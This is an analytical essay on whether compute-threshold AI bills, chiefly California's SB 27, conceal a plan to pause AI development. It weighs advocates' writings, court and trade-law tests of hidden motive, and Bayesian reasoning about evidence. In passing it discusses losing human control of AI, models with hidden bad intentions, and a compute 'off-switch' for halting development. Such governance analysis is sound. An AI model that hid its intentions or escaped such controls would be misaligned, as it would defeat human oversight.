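Lifland and colleagues call this one of their two main concerns about the bill. They think efficiency is probably already improving so fast that a new model below the threshold can beat the older, larger models that the company would be allowed to use after waiting several months. If companies could avoid the research cap in the same way, the bill would achieve even less. Lifland and colleagues want legislators to remove or revise the exemption.

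The rates of efficiency growth given earlier allow a rough test of their worry. A company can switch to a small new model without losing anything once efficiency gains make up for the difference in training compute.

| Efficiency gain per year | Time for a new 10^25 model to match an older 10^26 model | Time to match an older 5 × 10^26 model |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 25 months | 43 months |
| 10× | 12 months | 20 months |
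| 50× | 7 months | 12 months |

If efficiency improves tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, a company facing a 60-day wait would still be better off with its older 10^26 model than with a new one below the threshold. The loophole would therefore be less useful than Lifland and colleagues fear, at least at first. They could answer that AI is already speeding up research, so past rates are too low. A company might also distil the abilities of a large new model into a small one, which would save far more compute than ordinary efficiency gains. The exemption would still limit how much legislators could achieve by lengthening the wait. At tenfold a year, extending it beyond about 12 months would have no further effect on a company whose older model took 10^26 FLOP, because the company would use a small new model instead.

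The definition of a very large developer has a similar weakness. Lifland and colleagues point out that the $1 billion of spending must be on models above 10^25 FLOP, so a company might escape the whole regime by moving enough of its research to smaller models.

The 10^25 threshold in SB 27 would be a poor way to disguise a pause, because it protects research that the bill would otherwise slow down. The people who most want a slowdown are asking legislators to change it. Sacks made the more usual accusation when he attacked the same number in Anthropic's draft because he thought it would bring too many companies under the law.

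### Objections to the bill

Much of the early criticism came from people who like the bill. Mowshowitz reports that Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, supports some of its provisions but worries about limiting research to a fraction of a company's computing power. Mowshowitz expects "some very good objections" to its main provisions. He says he would not have endorsed such a bill a year ago because he feared officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. He says he endorses it now only because he thinks AI might be able to improve itself within a year.

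A fractional cap is open to manipulation. SB 27 counts operations but lets each developer choose how to measure them, so a company could choose the method, and assign its chips to tasks, to make its research share look as small as possible. Lifland and colleagues add that this is unfair because a company with many kinds of chips has more ways to do it. The cap also favours companies with many customers. A lab that uses nearly all its computing for research would have to cut that research sharply, while one that already uses most of its chips to serve the public might have to change little.

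Companies could also have others do the research. A startup could use a lab's newest model for AI research without waiting, and its work would not count towards the lab's cap. Lifland and colleagues worry that the lab would end up getting the results. Legislators could prevent this by restricting what customers do with the models, but the law would then apply to far more than five companies.

A more basic objection is that California can slow only the developers subject to its laws. Amodei argues against a pause because authoritarian states might build AI first, and the same argument applies to slowing down too much. He hopes that coordinated pacing would preserve America's lead, but a state law cannot arrange coordination with China. A one-year delay would erase a lead of several months if foreign developers continued at full speed. Supporters think the bill would give governments time to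 negotiate, but the negotiations might fail.

Delay also harms people, as Amodei explains better than most opponents of regulation. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so on his view a year's delay might lead to many deaths. SB 27 reduces this harm somewhat because it doesn't restrict customers' use of existing models. A hospital or drug company could keep using them, and might even find computing cheaper if labs moved chips out of research, but it would have to wait longer for better models.

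Some critics will call the bill regulatory capture. Mowshowitz replies that its restrictions fall on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which would be worse off than competitors the law doesn't cover. That answers the simplest version of the charge, but a company with a large customer business might still prefer SB 27 to a rule that limited every lab to the same amount of computing. Free-market critics such as Thierer can object without alleging hidden motives, since SB 27 would openly give regulators the job of slowing innovation.

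### What is left of the concealment claim

SB 27 would slow AI development if it worked as intended, and its supporters want that slowdown. Mowshowitz writes that the bill could seriously slow progress in capabilities and adds, "That's the point." Lifland and colleagues are "especially excited" about it because it might slow AI development.

The politicians say much the same. Becker argued that explosive growth in capabilities could leave humans unable to control AI, "so we have to be able to cap that, to throttle it back", according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). At the press conference where he and Bonta presented the bill, Becker complained that AI was "just moving too fast". White reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke beside them, promised "a safer pace of AI development". The remarks at that event strongly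 suggest that the bill was about more than disclosure.

A critic might look instead at how officials label the bill. Becker's office titled its video of the announcement *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*. The text below the video describes a law to ensure that AI safety "keeps pace with innovation" and doesn't mention slowing anything. A reader could easily think the law would speed up safety rather than slow innovation. "Pacing" is also a fairly new political term, and voters who haven't followed the debate might not know it.

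"Consumers" is also a strange choice, because the main fear behind the bill is that humanity will lose control of AI, which is more than a consumer problem. Officials probably chose the word because it is familiar and popular. It may also suit Bonta's office, which is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. According to Focal News, Bonta backs the bill partly to address the problems behind that lawsuit.

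This is ordinary political packaging, and it does not revive the concealment claim. A city that lowers a speed limit "to protect children" is choosing its most appealing reason, but everyone knows that cars will have to go slower. Becker likewise gives "safety" as the purpose of slowing AI, not as an alternative to it. The word "pacing" is in the same title, and he told reporters that he wanted to throttle the technology back. The case would be different if he had spoken only of consumers and denied that the bill would slow development.

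There are stronger grounds for suspecting that some supporters want to go further than SB 27 does. Lifland and colleagues hope the bill will give them time to move to "a durable slowdown", and one of the plans they point to is MIRI's draft treaty. They wrote this in the opening paragraph of a public article, two days after Becker introduced the bill. They also advised one of the bill's sponsors, so the argument that the bill is a first step is right about them. But the article does not show that Becker or Bonta wants the same thing.

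Becker's choice of bill is weak evidence that he doesn't want a moratorium. SB 11 shows that a California senator could propose one openly in December 2026, and Becker proposed something milder. He may have done so because he wants AI to continue at a lower speed, or because he thinks a moratorium can't pass. His public statements fit either explanation.

The numbers still blank in SB 27 will be better evidence of whether it is a pause. With a research share of 15% and a wait of 60 days, companies would keep training better models and "pacing" would be an accurate description, but a share close to zero would force them to stop. Legislators have to fill in these numbers in public before they vote, but the emergency-services office could change them every three months afterwards.

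## What advocates have written about their own strategy

By December 2026, SB 27's supporters had little reason to hide that they wanted to slow AI. Advocates' earlier writing, from when a slowdown was unpopular, is a better test of whether compute thresholds are a disguised pause. Much of it appeared on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, public websites where people worried about AI write mainly for one another and are often franker than lobbyists.

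### Before a slowdown was respectable

At the end of 2022, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people who feared extinction from AI had mostly dismissed the obvious idea of building it more slowly (Grace, 2022). She wrote that they thought a slowdown would require impossible coordination, hand the lead to more reckless developers, and offend friends at AI companies. Grace had no strong view on which measures to take, but thought the default answer to whether to try some of them should be "probably". If her account is right, few of these people were planning a slowdown before 2023, openly or secretly. She warned that she knew only her own corner of the community and that Washington might be different.

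Grace's list of ways to slow AI includes reducing the available compute, for example by regulating the production and trade of chips. It also includes persuading researchers to stop, changing how journals publish results, and agreeing on precautions in advance. She counts any rule that requires safety before a particular development as a way of slowing AI, because it "implies slower progress". Almost every safety law slows AI in that sense, so critics who quote an advocate of "slowing AI" need to check what the advocate means.

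Grace also complained that people flinched from the idea of slowing AI and considered only versions of it that appeared "under another conceptualization". A critic could take this as an admission that people were already considering slowdowns under other names. Her examples are "differential progress" (favouring safer lines of research over riskier ones) and coordination at the point of deployment. Neither is a compute threshold, and she wanted people to be more direct.

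A month before Grace's essay, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez urged more safety researchers to work on "buying time". Their companion post, *Ways to buy time*, noted that some of its suggestions had other benefits, such as making AI companies less likely to release dangerous systems. So before Biden's order or SB 1047 existed, at least a few people had said under their own names that they wanted more time.

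### Hubinger's route to a full stop

The closest thing to a written plan for a disguised stop concerns responsible scaling policies, or RSPs. In an RSP, a company says which dangerous abilities would make it stop training or releasing more capable models until its safeguards improved. Evan Hubinger, who had moved from MIRI to Anthropic and helped to draft its policy, described how RSPs could lead to binding law. Hubinger (2023), in *RSPs are pauses done right*, set out roughly these steps:

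1. Companies promise to stop scaling up their models when tests find certain abilities, and to resume only after meeting safety targets.
2. Governments turn these promises into law.
3. Researchers learn to understand models well enough to rule out hidden bad intentions.
4. Governments make that understanding a condition for training any model that might be able to take over.
5. Companies that can't meet the condition have to stop until they can.

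Hubinger expected the first policies to have "explicit holes" where the later safety tests belonged, because nobody yet knew how to write those tests. He also thought companies and governments would find it easier to agree early, since the strictest conditions would affect only future models.

Then he turned to readers who wanted a permanent stop. He sympathised with them but thought their goal unrealistic for now. He wrote that the best way to achieve it would still be his own plan with "RSP thresholds that are essentially impossible to meet". This is very close to what critics allege, because a rule that looked like a safety standard would work as a ban. A sceptic should look for such thresholds in any bill, as they are one way a threshold could become a stop.

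But Hubinger's thresholds are based on what a model can do, not on how much compute it took to train. He doesn't recommend setting impossible conditions, and he wanted companies to be able to resume. He also called these policies pauses in the title of a public post, which suggests he wasn't trying to disguise them. The post is good evidence that a supporter of conditional rules understood how they could become a halt, but not that anyone wrote a compute threshold for that purpose.

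The plan also went badly. At the start of 2025, a reviewer pointed out in a comment on the post that Anthropic had still not set its requirements for a more dangerous class of models, about a year and a half after publishing its policy. The reviewer doubted that most companies would adopt reasonable policies soon, or that American law would require them to.

### Karnofsky's preferred pause

Holden Karnofsky then worked at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded RAND and the Center for AI Safety. He was promoting RSPs when several people asked him to say publicly whether he wanted a pause. Karnofsky (2023) answered in *We're not ready*, "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now". His ideal pause would be global and would stop companies from training more capable models, developing better algorithms, and building more of the chips used for large training runs. He thought it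 plausible that the world should spend decades either paused or alternating between small advances and further pauses.

Karnofsky is unusually specific about compute. He thought an American law against training runs larger than those of the best existing models would probably be good, though he had very low confidence in this view. He expected a pause by executive order to be bad if enforcement was patchy and the next president was likely to reverse it. Biden set his compute threshold by executive order that same year, and Trump reversed it, but the order required only reports, not a pause.

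He was also unsure about banning large training runs without also restricting chips and algorithms. Developers might get around such a ban or persuade governments to lift it too soon, and then advance much faster than if there had been no pause. Someone who wants to halt AI may therefore have good reason to dislike a simple compute cap.

Karnofsky supported RSPs as a compromise with people who were less worried than he was. He thought the most valuable step was getting them to agree that the world should prepare for a pause at all, and wrote that "revising pause conditions can be done from there". His reasoning fits the first-step argument well. He published that reasoning so that nobody would take his support for the milder policy as opposition to a stricter one. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and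 OpenAI. A pause would probably have hurt that interest.

### Accusations of dishonesty from inside the movement

Some of the harshest accusations of concealment came from people who wanted a halt themselves. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy of Conjecture and a co-author who signs as Gabe described reasoning they said they had heard from too many people. In their summary, a speaker thinks that stopping progress towards human-level AI would be great but is infeasible, and so argues for something feasible. The speaker believes that sounding extreme would make people take the feasible proposal less seriously, and so decides to be tactical in what they say, without telling outright lies.

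They called this lying for personal gain. Their account supports Chau's suspicion that advocates watered down their message, and they both knew many of the people concerned. But the account is second-hand, and they identify almost none of the people who told them this.

The people Leahy and Gabe describe had given up on a stop and were promoting milder rules as the best they could get. Leahy and Gabe complained that this made a real stop harder to achieve. People kept telling the two of them that most of the AI safety community disagreed with them and saw an acceptable way to keep scaling. A milder rule would be a disguised pause only if it also led to a halt and its supporters expected it to.

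In a reply below the essay, one reader compared such advocates to a person who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because it can pass. The reader saw nothing dishonest in that unless the campaigner lied about preferring $20. Another reader asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy and in the labs' safety teams really wanted a stop, and worried about "accusations that genuine disagreement is secret dishonesty". Both replies are sound, but the first doesn't excuse people who are dishonest about their preferences, and those are the people Leahy and Gabe were complaining about.

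habryka and OliviaJ, in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a dialogue written in response, give more detail about Washington. OliviaJ, who had moved there, found it hard to explain fears of an AI takeover to officials. It was tempting to mention them briefly and then talk about terrorists, foreign adversaries, biological weapons and hacking, which were also true concerns and much closer to the policies under discussion. OliviaJ accepted the criticism that "we're systematically misleading people about how worried we are".

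This is better evidence for Chau's claim about bioterrorism than anything in SB 1047's legislative record, where the larger fears appear openly. It shows that at least one person working on policy was tempted to use national security arguments and knew they could mislead. But someone can play down a fear of extinction without hiding a plan to halt AI.

The other speaker, habryka, was less forgiving. He had often heard that effective altruists in Washington recruited one another into important policy jobs, asked the recruits to play down their connections, and punished people who talked about them. He also criticised RAND's Jason Matheny for answering "I don't know" when a senator asked how likely an AI apocalypse was and how soon it might come. The answer seemed evasive to habryka, though an honest person might also have given it. He feared that officials who discovered the network on their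 own would try to purge it. Both speakers were glad that Politico had written about it.

### MIRI's plain speaking

In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said it wanted the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Its communications manager rejected advice to be more diplomatic and save up credibility. MIRI thought that only a frank message would produce strong enough laws, and that ordinary bargaining would reduce most legislation to "ineffective compromises".

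In the meantime, MIRI made what it called a "less dramatic request", for governments and labs to install an "off-switch". A footnote defines this as international controls on compute sufficient to halt dangerous AI development, and quick procedures for using them. The document states both what the switch involved and that MIRI hoped governments would use it, although a legislator who heard only the phrase "off-switch" might imagine a button in a data centre.

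Advocates who speak frankly can also lose funding. At the end of 2024, MIRI reported a "much more uncertain funding position", because it did not know how many donors to its technical research would support its new campaign. That risk gave other organisations a reason to sound more moderate. MIRI thought its new strategy might equally be easier to fund, since more people now took the danger seriously.

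### Building the brakes

In March 2026, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, made a more careful case for what he called "building the brakes", so that society could restrain AI if the evidence showed that it had to. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) sees compute as a major source of leverage because frontier AI needs large amounts of it from a very specific supply chain. Algorithms are much harder to control, and as they improve, any computing power that escapes the controls becomes more dangerous.

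Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which stops further progress, from "green-lighting", which lets developers continue once they have shown that the next step is safe. Green-lighting is harder to arrange internationally, because countries might have to share their algorithms to prove to one another that the next step is safe. Carlsmith also worries that restraint could concentrate power, give authoritarian governments an advantage or cause a political backlash. Even so, he thinks a wiser civilisation would restrain AI quite a lot as it approached the most powerful systems.

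Critics are therefore right that some advocates want compute rules partly because the rules could help to stop AI. MIRI's request for an off-switch and the stages in its treaty paper are further examples. At least one commentator also wrote openly that registering training runs above a threshold like the 10^26 operations in Biden's order would lay the groundwork for a later power to halt them. But an advocate can want the power to stop AI development without wanting to use it now.

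None of these texts advises supporters to present a pause as a reporting rule. This is only moderately reassuring, since anyone planning to deceive legislators would be unlikely to say so on a public forum. It deserves some weight because Leahy, Gabe and habryka were looking for dishonesty among people they knew and were willing to embarrass them. They reported that these people had hidden their beliefs, played down their fears and concealed friendships. If they had also known of a plan to use compute thresholds to halt AI development, habryka would have had every reason to mention it as another abuse of trust. Leahy and Gabe might have been more tempted to keep quiet, because the plan would have served their own goal.

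### People and money behind several proposals

Thomas Larsen's career is one of the clearest links between the strict plans and the milder ones. He worked at MIRI, co-wrote the posts on buying time, and then founded the Center for AI Policy, whose model bill would have required permits for frontier models. Larsen wrote in *Introducing the Center for AI Policy* (August 2023) that the center's focus was building "stop button for AI" capacity in the US government.

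A recruitment notice from the Center for AI Policy, with a deadline at the end of October, instead described its focus as building capacity "to safeguard AI development". This wording does present the policy more mildly, and the notice gives no reason for it. But both announcements immediately go on to propose much the same powers, including hardware monitoring and licences for advanced AI, so a reader of either would learn that the government could refuse permission.

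Between the two, Larsen (2023) wrote in *Policy ideas for mitigating AI risk*, "I am not advocating for a pause right now". He thought a pause would be useful only if governments used it to set up rules that would still reduce the danger afterwards. He could want the government to have a stop button without wanting it pressed that autumn, so a critic can't simply read "stop button" as a call for an immediate halt. In October, Larsen (2023) told a federal advisory committee that the center existed to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI, so officials knew at least that much about its purpose.

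Larsen now works at the AI Futures Project, which wants a pause and is funded by donations and grants. Lifland and colleagues disclosed that it advised the Secure AI Project on SB 27. This links the stop-button group to the pacing bill, although Larsen himself may not have given the advice. He is also listed as a guest manager of the LTFF, a grant-making fund, in MATS's *Thomas Larsen*, a profile by a training programme he attended. On the funding site Manifund, where he had $100,000 to give away, Larsen wrote that in the near term he was excited about transparency measures for frontier developers. So a researcher at an organisation that wants a pause was openly willing to fund work on the mildest kind of rule. His Manifund budget was tiny compared with the hundreds of millions that wealthy donors have spent on AI safety.

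The sponsors of California's bills overlap too. The table combines the sponsor lists from the California Assembly's analyses of SB 1047 and SB 53 and from Data Governance Signal's report on SB 27.

| Sponsor | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | SB 27 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Economic Security California Action | Yes | Yes | No |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Yes | No | No |
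| Secure AI Project | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attorney General Rob Bonta | No | No | Yes |

Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53, a reporting law, in 2025 and SB 27, a bill to slow AI, just over a year later. A critic can fairly conclude that two of SB 53's three sponsors were willing to go much further once they had the chance. The sponsor lists don't show whether they wanted this all along or whether the incidents and faster progress of 2026 persuaded them. The third sponsor, Economic Security California Action, backed both earlier bills but isn't a sponsor of SB 27, so supporting a mild rule doesn't always lead to sponsoring a slowdown.

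### Quarrels over pauses and thresholds

Advocates have also disagreed publicly about strategy, which makes a shared secret plan less likely. Hubinger called pause advocacy "nebulous" and thought it gave governments nothing concrete to adopt. Leahy and Gabe said that companies were using RSPs to "safety-wash" the continued growth of AI. They disagreed about whether a conditional rule would bring a stop closer or replace it, and the people who most wanted a stop generally feared that it would replace it.

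The argument resumed in 2026 over Amodei's essays on pacing. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed his proposals for testing and embedded evaluators but thought governments should pause AI research and development "as soon as possible". Lifland argued that a pause would gain time and show China that America was serious about an international deal. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, America should resume as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, whereas Amodei seems to believe domestic measures could achieve most of it.

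Lifland's group is also unimpressed by measures that only look like a pause. It estimates that delaying one large pre-training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if other research continued. It also estimates that Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, if kept up throughout a rapid takeoff, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. These are medians from an uncertain model, but they explain why people who want a halt ask for far more than a rule about large training runs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likewise calls the standards Anthropic wants other companies to copy "woefully inadequate".

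### Changed minds

Several of these people now support more restraint than they once did, which could look like an admission of what they always wanted. Karnofsky wrote in 2023 that he had not favoured a pause a few years earlier. He changed his mind because researchers could by then learn a great deal from existing models, and because it was hard to rule out danger from slightly larger ones. Mowshowitz would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27 a year ago. Amodei argues that slowing down makes sense now but would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too limited for researchers to learn much about the risks from them.

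To show that any of them had concealed his view, a critic would need evidence, such as an old email or a colleague's account, that he already held it when he was saying something else. A later change of position isn't enough, especially when the person gives a reason and events make it plausible. Amodei's reason is open to challenge, because Karnofsky thought in 2023 that the models of the time were already worth pausing to study. Amodei also had a commercial interest in continuing. But these objections would show that he underrated the case for a pause or found it inconvenient, not that he secretly wanted one. He still opposes a pause, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

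## How to judge a claim that a policy hides its motive

If a critic found an email in which a bill's sponsor admitted to wanting a pause all along, it would show that the sponsor had misled people, but not whether the bill was a good one. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to accept or reject a claim because of where it came from. An argument that companies should report the theft of a model is equally good whether or not the person making it secretly wants to halt AI. A sincere legislator can also write a law that accidentally stops useful research.

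In the 1940s the writer C. S. Lewis made fun of a similar mistake, which he called Bulverism. The Bulverist assumes an opponent is wrong and goes straight to explaining what made them so foolish. People on both sides of the threshold debate do this, some by pointing to effective altruist donors and others to venture capital.

### When motives matter

Motives are still useful for predicting what people will do, especially when a law leaves officials a lot of discretion. SB 27 would let a state office adjust limits on AI research every three months, so its effect would depend heavily on what the office's staff wanted. A law that only makes companies publish a safety framework gives officials much less to decide. The motives that matter here are those of the people who will hold the power, who may not have drafted the law. Biden's advisers wrote a reporting threshold, and fifteen months later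 it was up to Trump what to do with it.

Motives also affect how far to trust a promise that a policy will stop at reporting requirements. A sponsor who privately wants a halt is more likely to come back next year with a stricter bill. But sponsors can't bind a legislature, whatever their motives, so it also makes sense to ask whose votes the stricter bill would need.

The third use is in weighing evidence. Someone who wants a slowdown may pick the most frightening forecast, and an investor may pick the highest estimate of compliance costs. Readers should discount such claims when nobody else can check them, for example when they rest on private conversations or unpublished tests. They have less reason to discount a calculation that anyone can repeat. The AI Futures Project wants SB 27 to pass, but an opponent can rerun its estimates with different numbers and see what changes.

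### What courts count as evidence of a hidden purpose

American judges generally avoid examining the motives of legislators and officials because they think doing so intrudes on the work of other branches of government. When they do examine motives, they often start from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp* (1977). A non-profit developer wanted to build 190 subsidised homes in a Chicago suburb where 27 of the 64,000 residents were black. The homes would probably have been racially integrated. The village refused to rezone the land, and the developer sued, alleging racial discrimination.

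The justices held that a decision's unequal effect is a starting point, but that it rarely proves a discriminatory purpose by itself. They listed other evidence that a judge should look at:

- the history behind the decision, especially earlier official acts with an improper purpose
- the particular events that led up to it
- departures from the normal procedure
- departures from the standards that officials usually apply
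- what the decision-makers said at the time, including in minutes and reports

The improper purpose doesn't have to be the only one or even the main one, because legislators rarely act for a single reason. The developer still lost. The village had zoned the area for single-family houses since 1959, and it had adopted the policy behind its refusal long before the developer arrived. The justices wrote that they would have had "a far different case" if the village had suddenly tightened its zoning when it learned of the plan. The equivalent for AI would be an agency that only collected reports for years and then demanded permits the week a company announced a record training run.

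Some residents who spoke against the homes may have been hostile to minorities. The trial judge did not accept this as proof of what the village's board wanted, and the Supreme Court let that finding stand. Critics of compute thresholds often overlook this distinction between a policy's supporters and the officials who adopt it when they quote a campaigner to show what a legislator intended.

In a footnote, the justices added that even if a discriminatory motive had been proved, the village could still have won by showing that it would have made the same decision without that motive. Similarly, if most legislators wanted companies' reports for their own sake, the law would have passed regardless of one sponsor's secret hope for a pause. The analogy is limited because racial discrimination by a government is unconstitutional, while wanting to slow AI is legal, so a critic can use the court's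 list of evidence but not its remedy.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) shows what successful proof looks like. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. His only stated reason was that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. More than 12,000 pages of internal documents and some further evidence suggested otherwise:

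- Ross began working on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was thinking about voting rights.
- His policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question, and saw the job as being to "find the best rationale".
- Commerce officials first sought a request from Homeland Security and from an immigration office in the Justice Department, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act.
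- The Justice Department's civil rights lawyers showed interest only after Ross contacted the attorney general, and their letter drew heavily on contributions from Commerce staff and advisers.
- The Justice Department then declined to discuss other ways of getting the data.

The majority concluded that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived" and upheld an order sending the decision back to the department. But it set a high bar for such a finding, because officials may start with firm preferences, look for allies, think about politics and have unstated reasons alongside the stated ones. The majority was troubled that the only reason Ross gave had played almost no part in his decision. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the court had never before invalidated an agency's action solely because it doubted the agency's sincerity.

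The court also considered the policy's merits separately from its motive, holding in the same judgment that asking the question was a reasonable choice on the evidence Ross had.

This standard is useful for judging thresholds because many advocates have mixed motives. An advocate may want companies to report dangerous incidents and also hope that the reports will one day persuade the public to accept a pause. Leaving the second reason unstated doesn't make the first one less genuine. To show that the stated reason was contrived, a critic would need evidence that the advocate cared little about the reports and had looked for a respectable reason to ask for them.

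### When trade judges call a restriction disguised

The critics' phrase closely resembles one in international trade law. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), now part of World Trade Organization (WTO) law, lets countries restrict trade for purposes such as protecting health or conserving natural resources. The WTO's *Article XX General Exceptions* sets out the condition that countries must not use these measures as a means of arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination or as a "disguised restriction on international trade". Negotiators added this condition in 1946, when the Dutch, Belgian and Luxembourg governments complained that countries often misused health rules to protect their own producers.

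In 1982 a GATT panel took "disguised" almost literally. The United States had banned Canadian tuna after Canada seized American fishing boats, and the panel thought the ban was not disguised because the Americans had publicly announced it as a trade measure. Canada objected that a public announcement should not be enough. On the panel's reading, a bill that openly calls for a pause could not be a disguised pause.

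In 1996, the WTO's Appellate Body read "disguised restriction" more broadly, to cover more than concealed restrictions. The case concerned an American clean-air rule that let domestic refiners measure their gasoline against their own past quality but held imported gasoline to a stricter common standard. The Appellate Body accepted that the rule fell within the exception for conservation. It still found a disguised restriction, because American officials had not adequately explored cooperation with Venezuela and Brazil, which might have made equal treatment practical, and had counted the costs of the stricter standard for domestic refiners but not for foreign ones. It concluded that the resulting discrimination "must have been foreseen".

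When a government ignores a less restrictive way to reach its stated goal, these judges count that as evidence of a hidden motive. A critic could apply the same reasoning to a bill whose sponsors say they only want information about large training runs. If the bill makes developers wait for a permit when a notice would have given officials the same information, the sponsors' stated goal doesn't explain the permit requirement.

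In another case that year, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled on Japanese taxes that favoured the local spirit shochu over imports such as vodka and whisky. It was applying a different article of the GATT, which forbids taxes that protect domestic products. The judges held that a tax could break this rule even if nobody had intended it to be protective. They did not need to sort through legislators' reasons, because a tax's protective effect can usually be seen in the "design, the architecture, and the revealing structure" of the tax.

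Trade lawyers can therefore call a measure disguised without accusing anyone of lying. If critics of thresholds use the word in this sense, they need to show only that a rule restricts AI far more than its stated purpose requires. That charge is fair against some licensing plans. But proving it would not show that anyone is hiding something, which is what most people will assume when they hear "disguised pause".

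### Bootleggers and Baptists

The judges in these cases examined one village board, one secretary or one national government, but a bill's backers may have very different reasons for supporting it. The economist Bruce Yandle gave the best-known account of such coalitions in his 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*. In parts of the United States, Baptists campaigned for laws against Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from the same laws because their legal competitors had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable public reason to support the laws, so the bootleggers could profit without arguing for them publicly.

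Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025) reproduces a passage where Yandle describes what industry and labour want from regulators, including protection from competition and technological change. A carefully written rule can give them this while citizens believe it serves only the public. Yandle wrote from experience as executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. His later article, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, called the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory "perhaps novel but crude", though other scholars had by then used it to explain subjects as different as antitrust law and the North American trade agreement.

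For compute thresholds, the obvious Baptists are people who fear a catastrophe, and the obvious bootleggers are large AI companies that can afford the paperwork. The analogy supports the charge of regulatory capture much better than the charge of a hidden pause. In Yandle's story, the bootleggers keep quiet about their selfish motive while the Baptists make their moral case in public. Critics who allege a disguised pause instead accuse the moral campaigners of hiding a goal that those campaigners think is right.

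The analogy also fails for a strict rule, because a bootlegger can keep selling during a Sunday ban, while a low compute cap would stop the large labs' own training runs. Evidence that a large lab expects to gain from a threshold is therefore slight evidence against a hidden pause, at least if the lab understands the bill.

Opponents of regulation form coalitions of this kind too. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper, applied the theory to a period of deregulation and found the pattern universal. Investors in AI startups stood to save money if SB 1047 failed, but some academics and open-source developers who campaigned against the bill sincerely feared that it would restrict research.

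### An invented example with numbers

Most evidence about motives is weak, so it helps to work out how much a given fact should change anyone's mind. Bayes' rule does this by comparing how likely the fact would be if the charge were true with how likely it would be if the charge were false:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the fact if the charge is true ÷ probability if it is false)

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a critic initially sees a 10% chance that a reporting bill conceals a plan for a pause, or odds of 1 to 9. The critic then learns that the bill's sponsor shares a funder with a group that wants a pause. The probability of a shared funder might be 0.9 if there were a hidden plan, but it might be 0.5 even without one, because a few donors fund much of the work on AI risk. The odds of a hidden plan therefore rise by a factor of 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8, which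 raises the critic's estimate from 10% to about 17%.

Next, the sponsor accepts an amendment that removes the government's power to block training. A sponsor with a hidden plan would be reluctant to give up that power, so the probability of accepting the amendment is 0.2 if there is a plan and 0.6 if there isn't. The odds of a hidden plan fall to a third of what they were, which brings its probability down to about 6%.

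| Bills remaining | With a hidden pause | Without one | Share with a hidden pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bills | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Those with a shared funder | 90 | 450 | 17% |
| Those whose sponsor also accepts the amendment | 18 | 270 | 6% |

The result depends on the inputs. A critic who started at 50% would finish at about 38%, which is still a serious suspicion. The amendment would also be much weaker evidence if people with a hidden plan were willing to accept any foothold. If they had a 0.5 probability of accepting the amendment, compared with 0.6 for people without a plan, the critic who started at 10% would finish at about 14%.

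Critics can easily go wrong by counting the same fact several times. People with the same funder tend to meet at the same conferences and hire one another, so once one such link exists, most of the others are likely and should hardly change the odds. Suppose a critic finds a shared funder, adviser and office, a former colleague and a joint conference. Treating these as five independent pieces of evidence, each multiplying the odds by 1.8, would wrongly raise a 10% suspicion to 68%.

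A document like those in the census case would be far stronger evidence. Suppose investigators had a 0.3 chance of finding a written plan for a concealed pause if one existed, and a 0.001 chance of finding something that looked like one if it didn't. Finding such a document would raise the probability of a concealed pause from 6% to about 95%. Searching and finding nothing would lower it only to about 4.5%, because careful people don't always write their plans down. The lack of a leaked memo is weak evidence of innocence. But someone who wants to convince a neutral reader should look for such a document before collecting more links between donors.

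### A checklist

The legal tests and the arithmetic suggest five checks for anyone who suspects that a threshold conceals a pause.

| Check | Makes a hidden pause more likely | Makes it less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Fit between stated aim and text | The bill contains powers to stop training that its stated aim doesn't need | Each duty serves the stated aim, and no official can block a training run |
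| Amendments accepted | Sponsors give up other benefits to keep a power to block | Sponsors give up the power to block and still support the bill |
| Private against public statements | Sponsors plan a halt in private and deny it in public | Private papers give the same reasons, or sponsors have already said publicly that they want a pause |
| Behaviour after enactment | Officials use reporting duties to stall projects, or sponsors seek a halt they had disowned | Officials collect the reports and training continues |
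| Whether any evidence could refute the charge | The critic names a test in advance and the sponsors fail it | The critic treats every possible outcome as confirmation |

The five checks shouldn't be added into a score, because they don't deserve equal weight. A private statement that contradicts a public one can outweigh everything else. The last check concerns the critic's reasoning more than the bill, and it follows from Bayes' rule. If refusing an amendment makes a hidden plan more likely, accepting it must make one less likely, so a critic who treats refusal as proof of the plan can't consistently treat acceptance as proof of clever tactics.

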